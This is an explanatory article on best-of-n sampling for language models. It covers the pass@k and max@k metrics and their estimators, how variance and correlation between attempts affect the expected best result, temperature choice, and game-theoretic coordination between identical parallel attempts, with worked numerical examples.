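# How an AI attempt should behave when only the best of several parallel attempts counts

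## What does it mean that only the best attempt counts?

A language model usually gives a different answer each time it runs on the same input, because it draws each piece of its output from a probability distribution. Developers take advantage of this with a practice called best-of-n, in which they run a model n times on one task and keep the best result. A failed try does little harm as long as another try succeeds and somebody can tell which one did.

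In a typical case, a developer starts five runs of a coding agent (a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop), each with the same bug report and a copy of the program. Four runs produce patches that break a test or leave the bug in place, and the fifth produces a patch that passes every test. The developer keeps the fifth patch and deletes the others. For the developer, the agent has fixed the bug, even though four of its five runs failed.

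Commercial products work this way. OpenAI's coding agent Codex carries out each task in its own isolated cloud environment, according to *Introducing Codex*. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that users could request several responses to one task and pick among them. *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a thread on the company's user forum, reproduces the announcement. An independent blog post, *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), describes a command-line version in which the user sets the number of attempts and each attempt gets its own container and chain of tool calls.

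### Attempts, policies and selectors

An *attempt* is the model's complete try at a task, from the first word to the finished patch. Research papers also call it a sample, a rollout, a trajectory or a completion. The *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the model uses to choose its outputs. All parallel attempts share one policy, and in the simplest arrangement none of them can see the others, so they differ only by chance.

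The *selector* is the test suite, learned scorer, person or vote that picks which attempt to keep. A *verifier* is a selector that marks each attempt correct or incorrect. The formulas below assume that it never errs, though real test suites do err. A *reward model* is a learned scorer whose score only approximates true quality. Developers use one where no test exists, for instance to rank essays. *Best-of-n* in the strict sense means making n attempts and keeping the one the selector scores highest.

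An early experiment shows how much the selector matters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced an older OpenAI model, also named Codex, and tested it on 164 short programming problems. A version with extra training solved 37.7% of them in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem and the unit tests as selector, it solved 77.5%. When the selector instead picked the attempt whose tokens (words or fragments of words) had the highest average log-probability under the model, the figure was 44.5%. Most of the gain from 100 attempts therefore depended on having the tests.

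### The pass@k formula

The standard measure of success under a verifier is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. The letter k stands for the number of attempts that a metric or a training objective assumes, while n stands for the number that somebody actually made. The success rate of a single attempt is pass@1, written p for one task. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

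pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose an agent has probability p = 0.2 of fixing a given bug on each attempt. If it makes five attempts, they all fail with probability 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33, which leaves a 67% chance that at least one patch works.

The formula applies to one task at a time. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its tasks' pass@k values, which can be far lower than the result of putting the average success rate into the formula. Chen and colleagues give three problems on which a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The mean is 0.36, for which the formula gives 99% with k = 10. The true average of the three pass@10 values is 63%, because ten attempts are almost certain to solve the easiest problem but still rarely solve the hardest. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, state the general result that applying the formula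 to the average success rate gives an upper bound on a benchmark's pass@k.

The counterpart of pass@k for graded work is *max@k*, the expected highest score among k attempts. If an attempt scores 2 or 8 with equal probability, max@1 is 5. Two attempts both score 2 a quarter of the time, so max@2 is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.5. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, max@k equals pass@k.

Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, objects that pass@k rises with k even for dice. Three rolls of a fair die show a six at least once 42% of the time, with no skill involved. The objection is strongest where nobody can recognise the good attempt afterwards. Chen and colleagues themselves describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle, which knows the unit tests in advance, choose the best of k attempts. A team with a reliable test suite has something close to that oracle, but other teams will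 succeed less often than their pass@k score suggests.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Nobody knows p exactly; an evaluator has only n attempts, of which c turned out correct. The most direct way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts per task and record whether any succeeded. That yields a single yes or no per task, so the result swings widely from one evaluation to the next. Chen and colleagues credit this procedure, and pass@k itself, to work from 2019 by Kulal and colleagues. Their own contribution was an estimator that makes better use of a larger batch of attempts:

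estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of k-sized draws from the n attempts that contain only failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the whole estimate as the share of k-sized draws with at least one success. Suppose c = 1 of n = 4 attempts is correct, and k = 2. Of the C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs, C(3, 2) = 3 contain two failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

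Inserting the observed success rate c/n into the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low on average. In the same example, it gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. This method amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same failure can appear twice in one pair, which cannot happen with two real attempts. The 2021 estimator draws without replacement. Each subset of k of the n attempts is then a set of k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the average over all subsets is correct in expectation.

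Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut's error persists even when n is more than five times k. The error shrinks as n grows, so a model can seem to improve only because somebody sampled it more often. They used n = 200 and values of k up to 100, so one batch of 200 attempts yields pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. With 50 successes in 200 attempts, for example, the estimator gives a pass@10 of 94.8% and the shortcut gives 94.4%.

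### Other ways to combine attempts

Keeping the best attempt is one of several ways to use or score repeated attempts. An evaluator may care about the average attempt. A system without a verifier can take a *majority vote*, also called self-consistency, and return the most common answer. Some users need every attempt to succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the probability that all k attempts succeed pass^k, and recommends this measure for agents that deal with customers, who expect the same service each time. In its example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts gets three in a row right only 42% of the time.

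| Rule | What counts | Formula | p = 0.2, five attempts | p = 0.75, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The typical attempt | p | 20% | 75% |
| Best | At least one attempt is correct | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 67% | 98% |
| Vote | The correct answer gets the most votes | Depends on the wrong answers | 6% | 84% |
| All must succeed | Every attempt is correct | p^k | 0.03% | 42% |

The figures for the vote assume that all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer, so the correct answer needs more than half of the votes. If no two wrong attempts agree, two correct votes out of five are enough, and the first figure rises from 6% to at least 26%. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) approximates success as reaching a fixed number of votes, because the exact number needed to win depends on how the model distributes its errors.

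They also give a formula for best-of-n with graded scores. Let L be the probability that one attempt scores strictly below some output y, and let q be the probability that one attempt produces y. If no other output has the same score as y, the system returns y with probability (L + q)^n − L^n, because every attempt must score at or below y and at least one must reach it. An output that appears in 1% of attempts and outscores everything else has L = 0.99, so with n = 100 the system returns it 63% of the time. Scores affect this probability only through how they rank outputs, so if a reward model wrongly puts an equally frequent bad output at the top, the system returns it just as often.

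*Tree search* does not fit into the table because it selects before the attempts are complete. The system pauses at a partial attempt, generates several continuations of it (*branches*), scores them and extends only the promising ones. A branch can be useful without finishing the task, as long as it can be extended into a good attempt.

### How the rule changes the headline

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute tested Anthropic's model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take human experts 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average, about two thirds of the attack. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, a single-attempt success rate of 30%. In its best attempts it took over the entire network, and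 AISI reported that it was the first model to do so. With n = 10 and c = 3, the estimator gives a pass@5 of 92%.

In May AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Their single-attempt success rates are therefore 60% and 30%, but their pass@5 scores are 100% and 92%, so a high k can hide a large gap in reliability. The 100% is also a result of the small batch, since with only four failures, any five of the ten attempts must include a success. The pass@5 scores may still be the relevant ones for a network's defender, because an intruder who can keep trying needs only one success. However, AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so failed attempts had no consequences, which might not be true elsewhere.

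A second case comes from mathematics and has a verifier close to the ideal. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, presents 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In the official run, each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with the same version of GPT-6 Astra. Across all attempts, it solved 5 problems: two in every attempt, one in 2 of 4 attempts, and two in only 1 of 3 attempts each.

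The extra attempts that raised the number of solved problems from 2 to 5 also had larger budgets and varied setups, so the gain can't be credited to repetition alone. Budget explains at least part of it, because all three additional problems took more than $300 to solve each time. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the benchmark, that the model solved one of the three during the official run for $405, but that they did not count it because of the cost. Spending grew faster than the number of solutions, from about $20,000 for the official run to more than $220,000 in total, or from roughly $10,000 to $44,000 per solved problem.

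Another 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining problems solved none of them. A reader who heard only of the five solutions could not work out a success rate, and Adamczewski and Bloom make this complaint about most announcements of AI results in mathematics. For this reason, Epoch's benchmark page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), separates the results of the official run, Epoch's other attempts and solutions from outside. It listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026.

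### Gradients and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Verifiers are also used in training. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its probability p of success on a task depends on all of them. The *gradient* of p lists, for each parameter, the rate at which p changes when that parameter increases slightly. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps in the direction of the gradient, because such a step raises p more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

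*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* is training that raises the probability of attempts that an automatic verifier accepts. OpenAI trained the first model behind its Codex agent by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where tests can serve as the verifier. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, and the verifier scores each of them. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation to get each attempt's *advantage*. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

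With one correct attempt in a group of five, the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. If all five fail or all five succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The program doesn't need the reason an attempt passed. Barakat and colleagues write the gradient of p as an average over attempts, where each correct attempt contributes the direction that makes it more likely and each wrong attempt contributes zero. Subtracting the group average reduces the noise without changing the expected direction. This form of training optimizes pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, but researchers have also built versions that optimize pass@k.

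## Why does taking the best of several attempts reward variance?

When attempts are marked on a scale and only the best one counts, a method that does worse on average can still give the better result. Suppose a developer wants a model to write an essay, and a selector marks every attempt without error. A safe method produces conventional essays whose marks have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation (a measure of how far marks typically lie from the mean) of 5. A bold method produces unusual essays whose marks have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. Both sets of marks follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve in which about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

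For a single attempt, the developer should choose the safe method, which scores ten points more on average. With ten attempts, the bold method is better, because its best essay averages 83.1 and the best safe essay averages 77.7.

### The expected best of n scores

Statisticians call the values in a sorted sample its *order statistics*, and the maximum is the highest of these. *Expected values of normal order statistics* (Harter, 1961) traces work on them back to at least 1902, when Karl Pearson solved a general version of a problem from Francis Galton.

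The best of n scores is at or below x only if all n scores are. TU Delft's *Asymptotic Model*, part of an online textbook, explains that if the attempts are independent and each scores at or below x with probability F(x), the best score is at or below x with probability F(x)^n. For example, a normally distributed score falls below its mean half the time, but the best of ten falls below that mean with probability 0.5^10, or about once in a thousand batches.

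The average of the best score follows from a change of units. Each score equals μ + σZ, where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since μ and σ are the same for all attempts, the attempt with the highest Z also has the highest score. Therefore

expected best = μ + σ·m(n),

where m(n) is the expected highest of n independent draws of Z. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) derives this formula by integration for the best of n trained models, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the same result for best-of-n with language models.

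No exact general formula for m(n) exists, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page with code for the purpose, compares many ways to compute it. These are the values for the essay example:

| Attempts n | m(n) | Expected best, safe method | Expected best, bold method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 74.2 | 72.7 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
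| 10 | 1.54 | 77.7 | 83.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 82.5 | 97.6 |

The bold method's mean is 10 points lower than the safe method's and its standard deviation is 10 points higher, so its expected best score is higher once m(n) exceeds 1. With four attempts, the two methods' expected best scores are almost equal, but the bold method's best score varies three times as much from batch to batch, because that variation is also proportional to σ. A developer who runs a single batch of four and wants a predictable result might reasonably stay with the safe method.

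MacIver stated the general rule in a 2014 blog post, *The virtue of high variance approaches*, using the example of people who work independently on something like an invention, where everybody can copy the best result. Raising each person's mean by one point raises the expected best by one point, and raising each person's standard deviation by one point raises it by m(n). With four or more people, an extra point of standard deviation therefore raises the expected best more than an extra point of mean. If the results add up instead, as when each person helps different patients, only the mean affects the expected total. MacIver called the model overly simplistic because quality isn't a single number and probably isn't normally distributed, and because independence is hard to achieve.

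The reward grows slowly with the number of attempts. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates m(n) by (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, which gives 3.24 for a thousand attempts and 4.87 for a million. The simpler expression √(2 ln n) is an upper bound that is much too high for small n. For ten attempts it gives 2.15, but the true value is 1.54.

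This matters when somebody uses the simple expression to find where two methods cross. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use it to estimate when scores with the larger spread overtake scores with the higher mean. Their estimate, which they describe as leading-order, is exp(d²/(2s²)) attempts, where d is the difference between the means and s the difference between the standard deviations. This gives 1.6 attempts for the two essay methods, but the table shows that the bold method needs four.

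### Luck that all attempts share

The calculation so far assumes that each attempt's luck is independent. Some luck is shared by the whole batch, for example when an ambiguous word in the prompt is misinterpreted in every essay. Replacing Z with √ρ·S + √(1 − ρ)·E accounts for this shared luck. S is one standard normal draw that all attempts share, E is a separate standard normal draw for each attempt, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two attempts.

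S moves all scores up or down together. It can't make one attempt better than another, and its average is zero, so only E contributes to the gain:

expected best = μ + σ·√(1 − ρ)·m(n).

*Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) uses this split to bound a maximum in an unrelated matching problem. With ρ = 0.5 for both essay methods, the factor √(1 − ρ) is 0.71, and the best of ten averages 75.4 for the safe method and 76.3 for the bold one. The bold method now needs eight attempts to beat the safe one, compared with 28 at ρ = 0.75 and about 760 at ρ = 0.9.

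The factor is exact only for normal scores, but it also appears in an upper bound that holds for any distribution. A theorem in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) implies that if n scores each have standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the expected best score is at most σ·√(1 − ρ)·(n − 1)/√n above the mean.

The size of ρ depends on what the developer measured. If she ran each method once on many essay topics, some of the spread in her marks comes from some topics being easier than others. An easy topic raises the marks of all its attempts together, so taking the best attempt gains nothing from this part of the spread. σ·√(1 − ρ) is the standard deviation among attempts at the same topic, and she can measure it directly by running a method many times on one topic.

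Fresh attempts at the same task are often nearly independent. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) report almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem and attribute the correlation in their data to differences between problems. *UpSkill* (2026) warns that identical prompts can produce strongly correlated attempts, especially when the model's choices are nearly deterministic. A model with no randomness would write the same essay ten times, so the last nine attempts could not improve on the first.

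Shared luck also lowers the chance that at least one attempt passes a test. The coding agent with a 20% success rate had a 67% chance of producing a working patch in five independent attempts. Suppose instead that the 20% is an average over two equally likely situations. Either the bug report points to the right file and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, or it points to the wrong file and every attempt fails. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5) = 46%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%.

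A common shortcut is to count k correlated attempts as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. *UpSkill* suggests this but describes it as crude. In the example, ρ is 0.25, so five attempts count as 2.5, which predicts a success rate of 43%, close to the true 46%. For 100 attempts the shortcut predicts 58%, which is impossible in this example. Bay and Yearick derive the same expression for the precision of an average success rate, where it is exact. They treat the chance of at least one success separately because it depends on the whole distribution of success rates. Their ceiling of 1/ρ effective attempts doesn't apply to the maximum of normal scores either, because correlation slows that maximum's growth but doesn't stop it.

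### Spread has to reach upwards

Standard deviation measures spread in both directions, but only upward spread raises the best score. A third method might score 70 in nine attempts out of ten and crash with a score of 0 in the tenth. Its standard deviation is 21, larger than the bold method's, but all of that variance comes from the crashes. Taking the best attempt discards the crashes but never yields more than 70, so even with a hundred attempts this method remains behind the safe one.

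In a symmetric example from MacIver (2014), *Relaxing some assumptions from the "high variance strategies" post*, each attempt scores either μ + σ or μ − σ with equal probability. The expected best is μ + σ·(1 − 2^(1 − n)), because all n attempts get the low score with probability 2^(−n). The multiplier of σ is below 1 for every n, so an extra point of mean is always worth more than an extra point of standard deviation. The extra point of standard deviation can be worth more in a large enough group only if scores keep some chance of landing clearly above μ + σ.

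The shape of the upper end, or *tail*, also determines how fast the best score grows. Yano and colleagues use a classical theorem showing that the maximum, after rescaling, can approach only three types of distribution as attempts increase. Scores with a fixed upper limit typically lead to one type, light-tailed scores such as normal ones to another, and heavy-tailed scores such as Pareto ones to the third. The table below compares an example of each, all with the bold method's mean of 60 and standard deviation of 15. In the uniform case, every score between about 34 and 86 is equally likely. In the Pareto case, a score far above the mean becomes about eight times rarer when its distance from the mean doubles.

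| Shape of the scores | Best of 4 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (upper limit) | 75.6 | 81.3 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Normal (light tail) | 75.4 | 83.1 | 97.6 | 108.6 |
| Pareto (heavy tail) | 72.3 | 85.1 | 143.0 | 268.6 |

With four attempts, the heavy-tailed (Pareto) method does worst, because most of its scores are a little below the mean and its high scores are too rare to appear often. With a thousand attempts, it is far ahead. Its gain grows roughly with the cube root of the number of attempts, n, while the uniform method gains almost nothing more after a hundred attempts. *Extreme Values* (2024), a set of university lecture notes, shows that the gap between the uniform method's best score and its upper limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

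The mean and standard deviation are therefore little help in predicting the best result of a large batch without knowledge of the tail. If essay marks stop at 100, the normal model fails, because it would put a mark above 100 in about a third of all batches of 100 bold essays. The profit from an invention, by contrast, has no obvious maximum. A separate problem is that if the score is faulty, the highest scores may belong to bad attempts.

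### When a score only has to clear a bar

Often a higher score has no extra value once an attempt is good enough, as with a patch that passes every test. In such cases, the pass@k formula gives the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds. For every n, that chance rises with the success rate of a single attempt, so the method most likely to succeed in one attempt is also the best for any number of attempts.

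With a bar of 80, a single attempt reaches the bar 9.1% of the time using the bold method and 2.3% using the safe method. The bold method is therefore the right choice even for one attempt, although its average score is ten points lower. With a bar of 65, the safe method succeeds 84% of the time and the bold method 37%, so the safe method is right for any number of attempts. With a bar of 75, both methods succeed 16% of the time.

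MacIver's *Another take on high variance strategies* compares the benefit of raising a group's mean μ with that of raising its standard deviation σ. Each person's chance of clearing a bar t depends only on (t − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the bar, and a lower number is better. A small increase in σ reduces this number more than an equal increase in μ exactly when t is greater than μ + σ. So a group of any size should seek more spread if its mean is more than one standard deviation below the bar, and raise its mean if it is closer. MacIver's printed formula gives the probability that everybody clears the bar, but the conclusion also holds for the probability that at least one person does.

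This result is consistent with the earlier table, where the better essay method depended on n. When scores are positive, the expected best score equals the chance that the best attempt clears a bar, added up over all possible bars. For any n, the safe method is more likely to clear any given bar below 75, and the bold method any given bar above it. But n changes the size of the advantage at each bar. With ten attempts, both methods clear 65 at least 99% of the time, so the safe method's advantage there nearly vanishes, while the bold method's lead at 80 grows from 7 percentage points to 41.

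### One setting for many tasks

Chen and colleagues' experiments with Codex seem to contradict the fixed-bar result. The researchers varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token. For one model, the best temperature was about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, even though every problem had a fixed set of tests to pass.

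*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) shows that if attempts are independent and the verifier is perfect, the temperature that maximizes pass@1 on a single task also maximizes pass@k for every k. The best temperature for a benchmark can therefore change with k only because its tasks respond differently to temperature.

In one of Jeong's examples, half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers the success rate per attempt from 60% to 30% on easy tasks and raises it from 25% to 40% on hard ones. With one attempt, the best temperature is 0, because the easy tasks lose more than the hard ones gain. With ten attempts, the easy tasks are almost always solved even at a lower success rate per attempt, so the best temperature rises to 0.67. This gives an average pass@10 of 99.0%, compared with 97.2% at temperature 0.

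More attempts don't always call for more randomness. Jeong also constructs a benchmark in which, as the temperature rises, the success rate falls from 70% to 10% on a fifth of the tasks and climbs from 20% to 80% on the rest. The best temperature for one attempt is 1, where the majority of tasks do best and the other fifth do worst. With three attempts, the best temperature drops to 0.72, and as the number of attempts grows very large, it approaches 0.42, where both groups have the same success rate. In both examples, adding attempts makes the best temperature depend more on whichever tasks are failing at the current setting.

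Jeong's paper is purely theoretical, but Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature affects success on real tasks. They tested four models on coding, mathematics and theory-of-mind questions, typically with 1,500 attempts per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak. Either the model solved the question at temperature 0 and did worse as the temperature rose, or it failed at 0, improved up to some temperature and then declined. The best temperature varied between questions and, on average, with their difficulty.

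A developer could respond by spreading the attempts over several temperatures. Orly and colleagues computed the best possible mix and found that it beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature separately for each k. Their explanation is that only questions with a success rate of around 1/k are in doubt. The model solves much easier questions at almost any temperature and fails much harder ones regardless, so the temperature only has to suit the questions in between.

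A developer with one bug and one reliable test suite should therefore use the method with the highest success rate on that bug, regardless of the number of attempts. The number of attempts affects the choice when a better result is always worth more, as with essays or inventions, or when one method has to handle tasks of different difficulty. For graded work, more attempts favour the method with more varied results only if the attempts vary independently and some reach scores that the safer method rarely does.

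## How should one attempt choose when identical attempts run beside it?

A model often has to decide where to look for a bug before it knows which place is right. Its parallel copies face the same decision with the same information, and the best choice for one copy depends on what the others do. The following example is an original calculation with made-up probabilities.

Suppose a program has a bug that is in module A with probability 0.6 and in module B with probability 0.4. Each attempt has time to inspect only one module and fixes the bug if it inspects the right one. A lone attempt should pick A, which works 60% of the time. Two attempts that both pick A also succeed 60% of the time, because the second only repeats the work of the first.

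Suppose instead that each attempt picks A with probability q, independently of the other. If the bug is in A, both attempts miss it with probability (1 − q)². If it is in B, both miss it with probability q². The chance that at least one attempt finds the bug is therefore

0.6(1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.4(1 − q²).

This expression has slope 1.2 − 2q, so it peaks at q = 0.6, where the pair succeeds 76% of the time. Each attempt now succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, so pass@1 falls by 8 percentage points and pass@2 rises by 16. A developer who could send one attempt to each module would always get a working patch.

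A model that doesn't know where the bug is needs one policy for two possible tasks, much as the developer had to set one temperature for a whole benchmark. This is why the best policy for one attempt here is not the best for two.

With n attempts, the best q satisfies 0.6(1 − q)^(n − 1) = 0.4q^(n − 1), which gives these values:

| Identical attempts | Best q | At least one succeeds | A single attempt succeeds |
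|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 76.0% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 87.9% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 97.0% | 50.5% |

The best policy may leave some possibilities untried. Suppose a bug is in one of three modules, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two attempts should each pick the likeliest module with probability 2/3, the next with probability 1/3, and never the third. The third module is worth inspecting only when there are four or more attempts. The chance that the bug is there then exceeds the chance that it is in a given likelier module and all the other attempts miss it.

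### An attempt matters only when the others fail

If another attempt succeeds, the developer gets a working patch whatever this one does. An attempt therefore affects the result only if all the others fail, so it should pick the module most likely to contain the bug *given that the others missed it*.

Suppose the other attempt picks A with probability 0.6. The chance that the bug is in A and the other attempt looked in B is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The chance that the bug is in B and the other attempt looked in A is 0.4 × 0.6, also 0.24. So if the other attempt failed, the bug is equally likely to be in either module. If the other attempt picked A with probability 0.7, the two chances would be 0.18 and 0.28, and this attempt should pick B. With probability 0.5, they would be 0.30 and 0.20, and it should pick A.

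Economists use the same reasoning about voters. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) describes an election over a change that everybody wants if it is cheap and nobody wants if it is costly. At least one voter knows the cost, and the uninformed voters are 90% confident that it is high. Suppose they all therefore vote against the change. An uninformed voter can then affect the outcome only if somebody else voted for the change, which only informed voters do, and only when the cost is low. She should therefore vote for the change, because her vote matters only when the cost is low.

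If all the uninformed voters followed this argument, however, they could pass the change and do great harm. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example, they should abstain and leave the decision to the informed voters. In the module example, a perfect verifier never lets a wrong attempt displace a correct one, so the attempts have no such reason to abstain and should all try, but not all in the same place.

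The uninformed voters' difficulty also arises between copies of a model. If an attempt expects its copy to pick A and treats that as fixed, it picks B, because checking A twice adds nothing, while checking both A and B raises the pair's chance of success from 60% to 100%. But the copy has the same information and may reason the same way. Then both pick B and succeed only 40% of the time. If each then expects the other to pick B, both return to A.

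*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes this problem in terms of *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what it causes while holding everything else fixed. A decision maker who considers changing a single action this way may imagine behaviour that no policy could produce. Here, that behaviour is one attempt on each module, which two copies with the same deterministic policy can never achieve.

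At q = 0.6, the pair succeeds 76% of the time whichever module this attempt inspects, so no copy gains by switching. A single attempt also gains nothing by randomising, since it could always pick A without lowering the pair's chance of success, as long as its copy continued to randomise. But if both always picked A, the pair's success rate would fall back to 60%. The reason to randomise therefore comes from considering the policy that all the copies share.

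Explorers who compete for private prizes can reach the same policy if the prize rule is right. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018) studies searchers who may arrive at the same site, and proves that rewarding a searcher only if nobody else is there gives the best coverage that a shared policy can achieve.

### Choosing in advance or in the middle of the task

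A well-known puzzle concerns the difference between choosing a policy and choosing an action. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a driver planning his trip home from a bar. The second highway exit takes him home, with a payoff of 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. At an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. They call this *absentmindedness*, a special case of *imperfect recall*, in which a decision maker loses information he once had.

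If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to continue at every exit and accept the motel. When he reaches an exit, he considers it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving appears to have an average payoff of 2. But if he leaves whenever he reaches an exit, he always leaves at the first and gets 0. A driver who leaves for this reason makes the same mistake as the attempt that picks B because it expects its copy to pick A.

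Randomising helps him too. If he leaves each exit with probability x, his expected payoff is 4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)², which peaks at 4/3 when x = 1/3. He has to randomise afresh at each exit, because a single coin toss in the bar would only commit him to leaving at the first exit or staying on the highway. Similarly, two attempts need separate tosses to have a chance of choosing different modules, because one toss for the whole batch would send both to the same one. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that fresh randomisation can beat every fixed plan only where there is absentmindedness, a result they credit to Isbell (1957).

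They also describe Isbell's reading of imperfect recall, in which the decision maker is an organisation. Its many agents share the same interests but follow simple common instructions because they can't communicate well. Parallel attempts are in a similar situation.

The puzzle returns when the driver reconsiders his randomised plan at an exit. With x = 1/3, he reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so over many trips 3/5 of the exits he encounters are first exits. If he uses 3/5 as his probability of being at the first exit and assumes that any new rule will also apply at a later exit, he prefers to leave with probability 2/3. The only rule he would never want to revise this way is to leave with probability 5/9, and its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is just 1.19.

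Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver's considerations when planning differ from those at an exit, but that this creates no paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit controls only his action there. He knows that he reasons the same way at the other exit, and that he can coordinate the two actions only before he sets out.

On this view, the driver assumes he would leave at the other exit with probability 1/3. Leaving now then has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing has a payoff of 1 if this is the second exit and an average of 2 if it is the first, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, he has no reason to abandon his plan. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) cites the general result that a plan that is optimal in advance also passes Aumann, Hart and Perry's test at the moment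 of action. Piccione and Rubinstein proved a version of it in their original paper.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) nevertheless deny that this settles the puzzle. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, they ask why a driver should believe that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. Both sides have a point when the decision makers are copies of a model. As Aumann, Hart and Perry's approach assumes, one run's choice doesn't cause another's. But if a line of reasoning leads one run to choose B, it will probably lead others to choose B too, so a run that treats their choices as unrelated to its own is likely to mispredict them.

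Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, proposes rewriting such problems so that no decision maker faces two choices they can't tell apart. The driver becomes two agents, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein object that hardly anybody would think of himself as two people, but this objection is weak for parallel attempts, which are separate runs. They also note that Gilboa's version adds an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues, with a payoff of 2. A single driver can't achieve this, just as two identical attempts can't reliably take one module each.

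### Why the best shared policy is an equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone. When all players receive the same payoff and have interchangeable roles, the policy that works best if everybody uses it is always a Nash equilibrium. *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) uses this property of common-interest games to study voters who want the same outcome but have different information. It shows that if honest voting makes a group more accurate than any one member, then some equilibrium does too, even if honest voting isn't an equilibrium.

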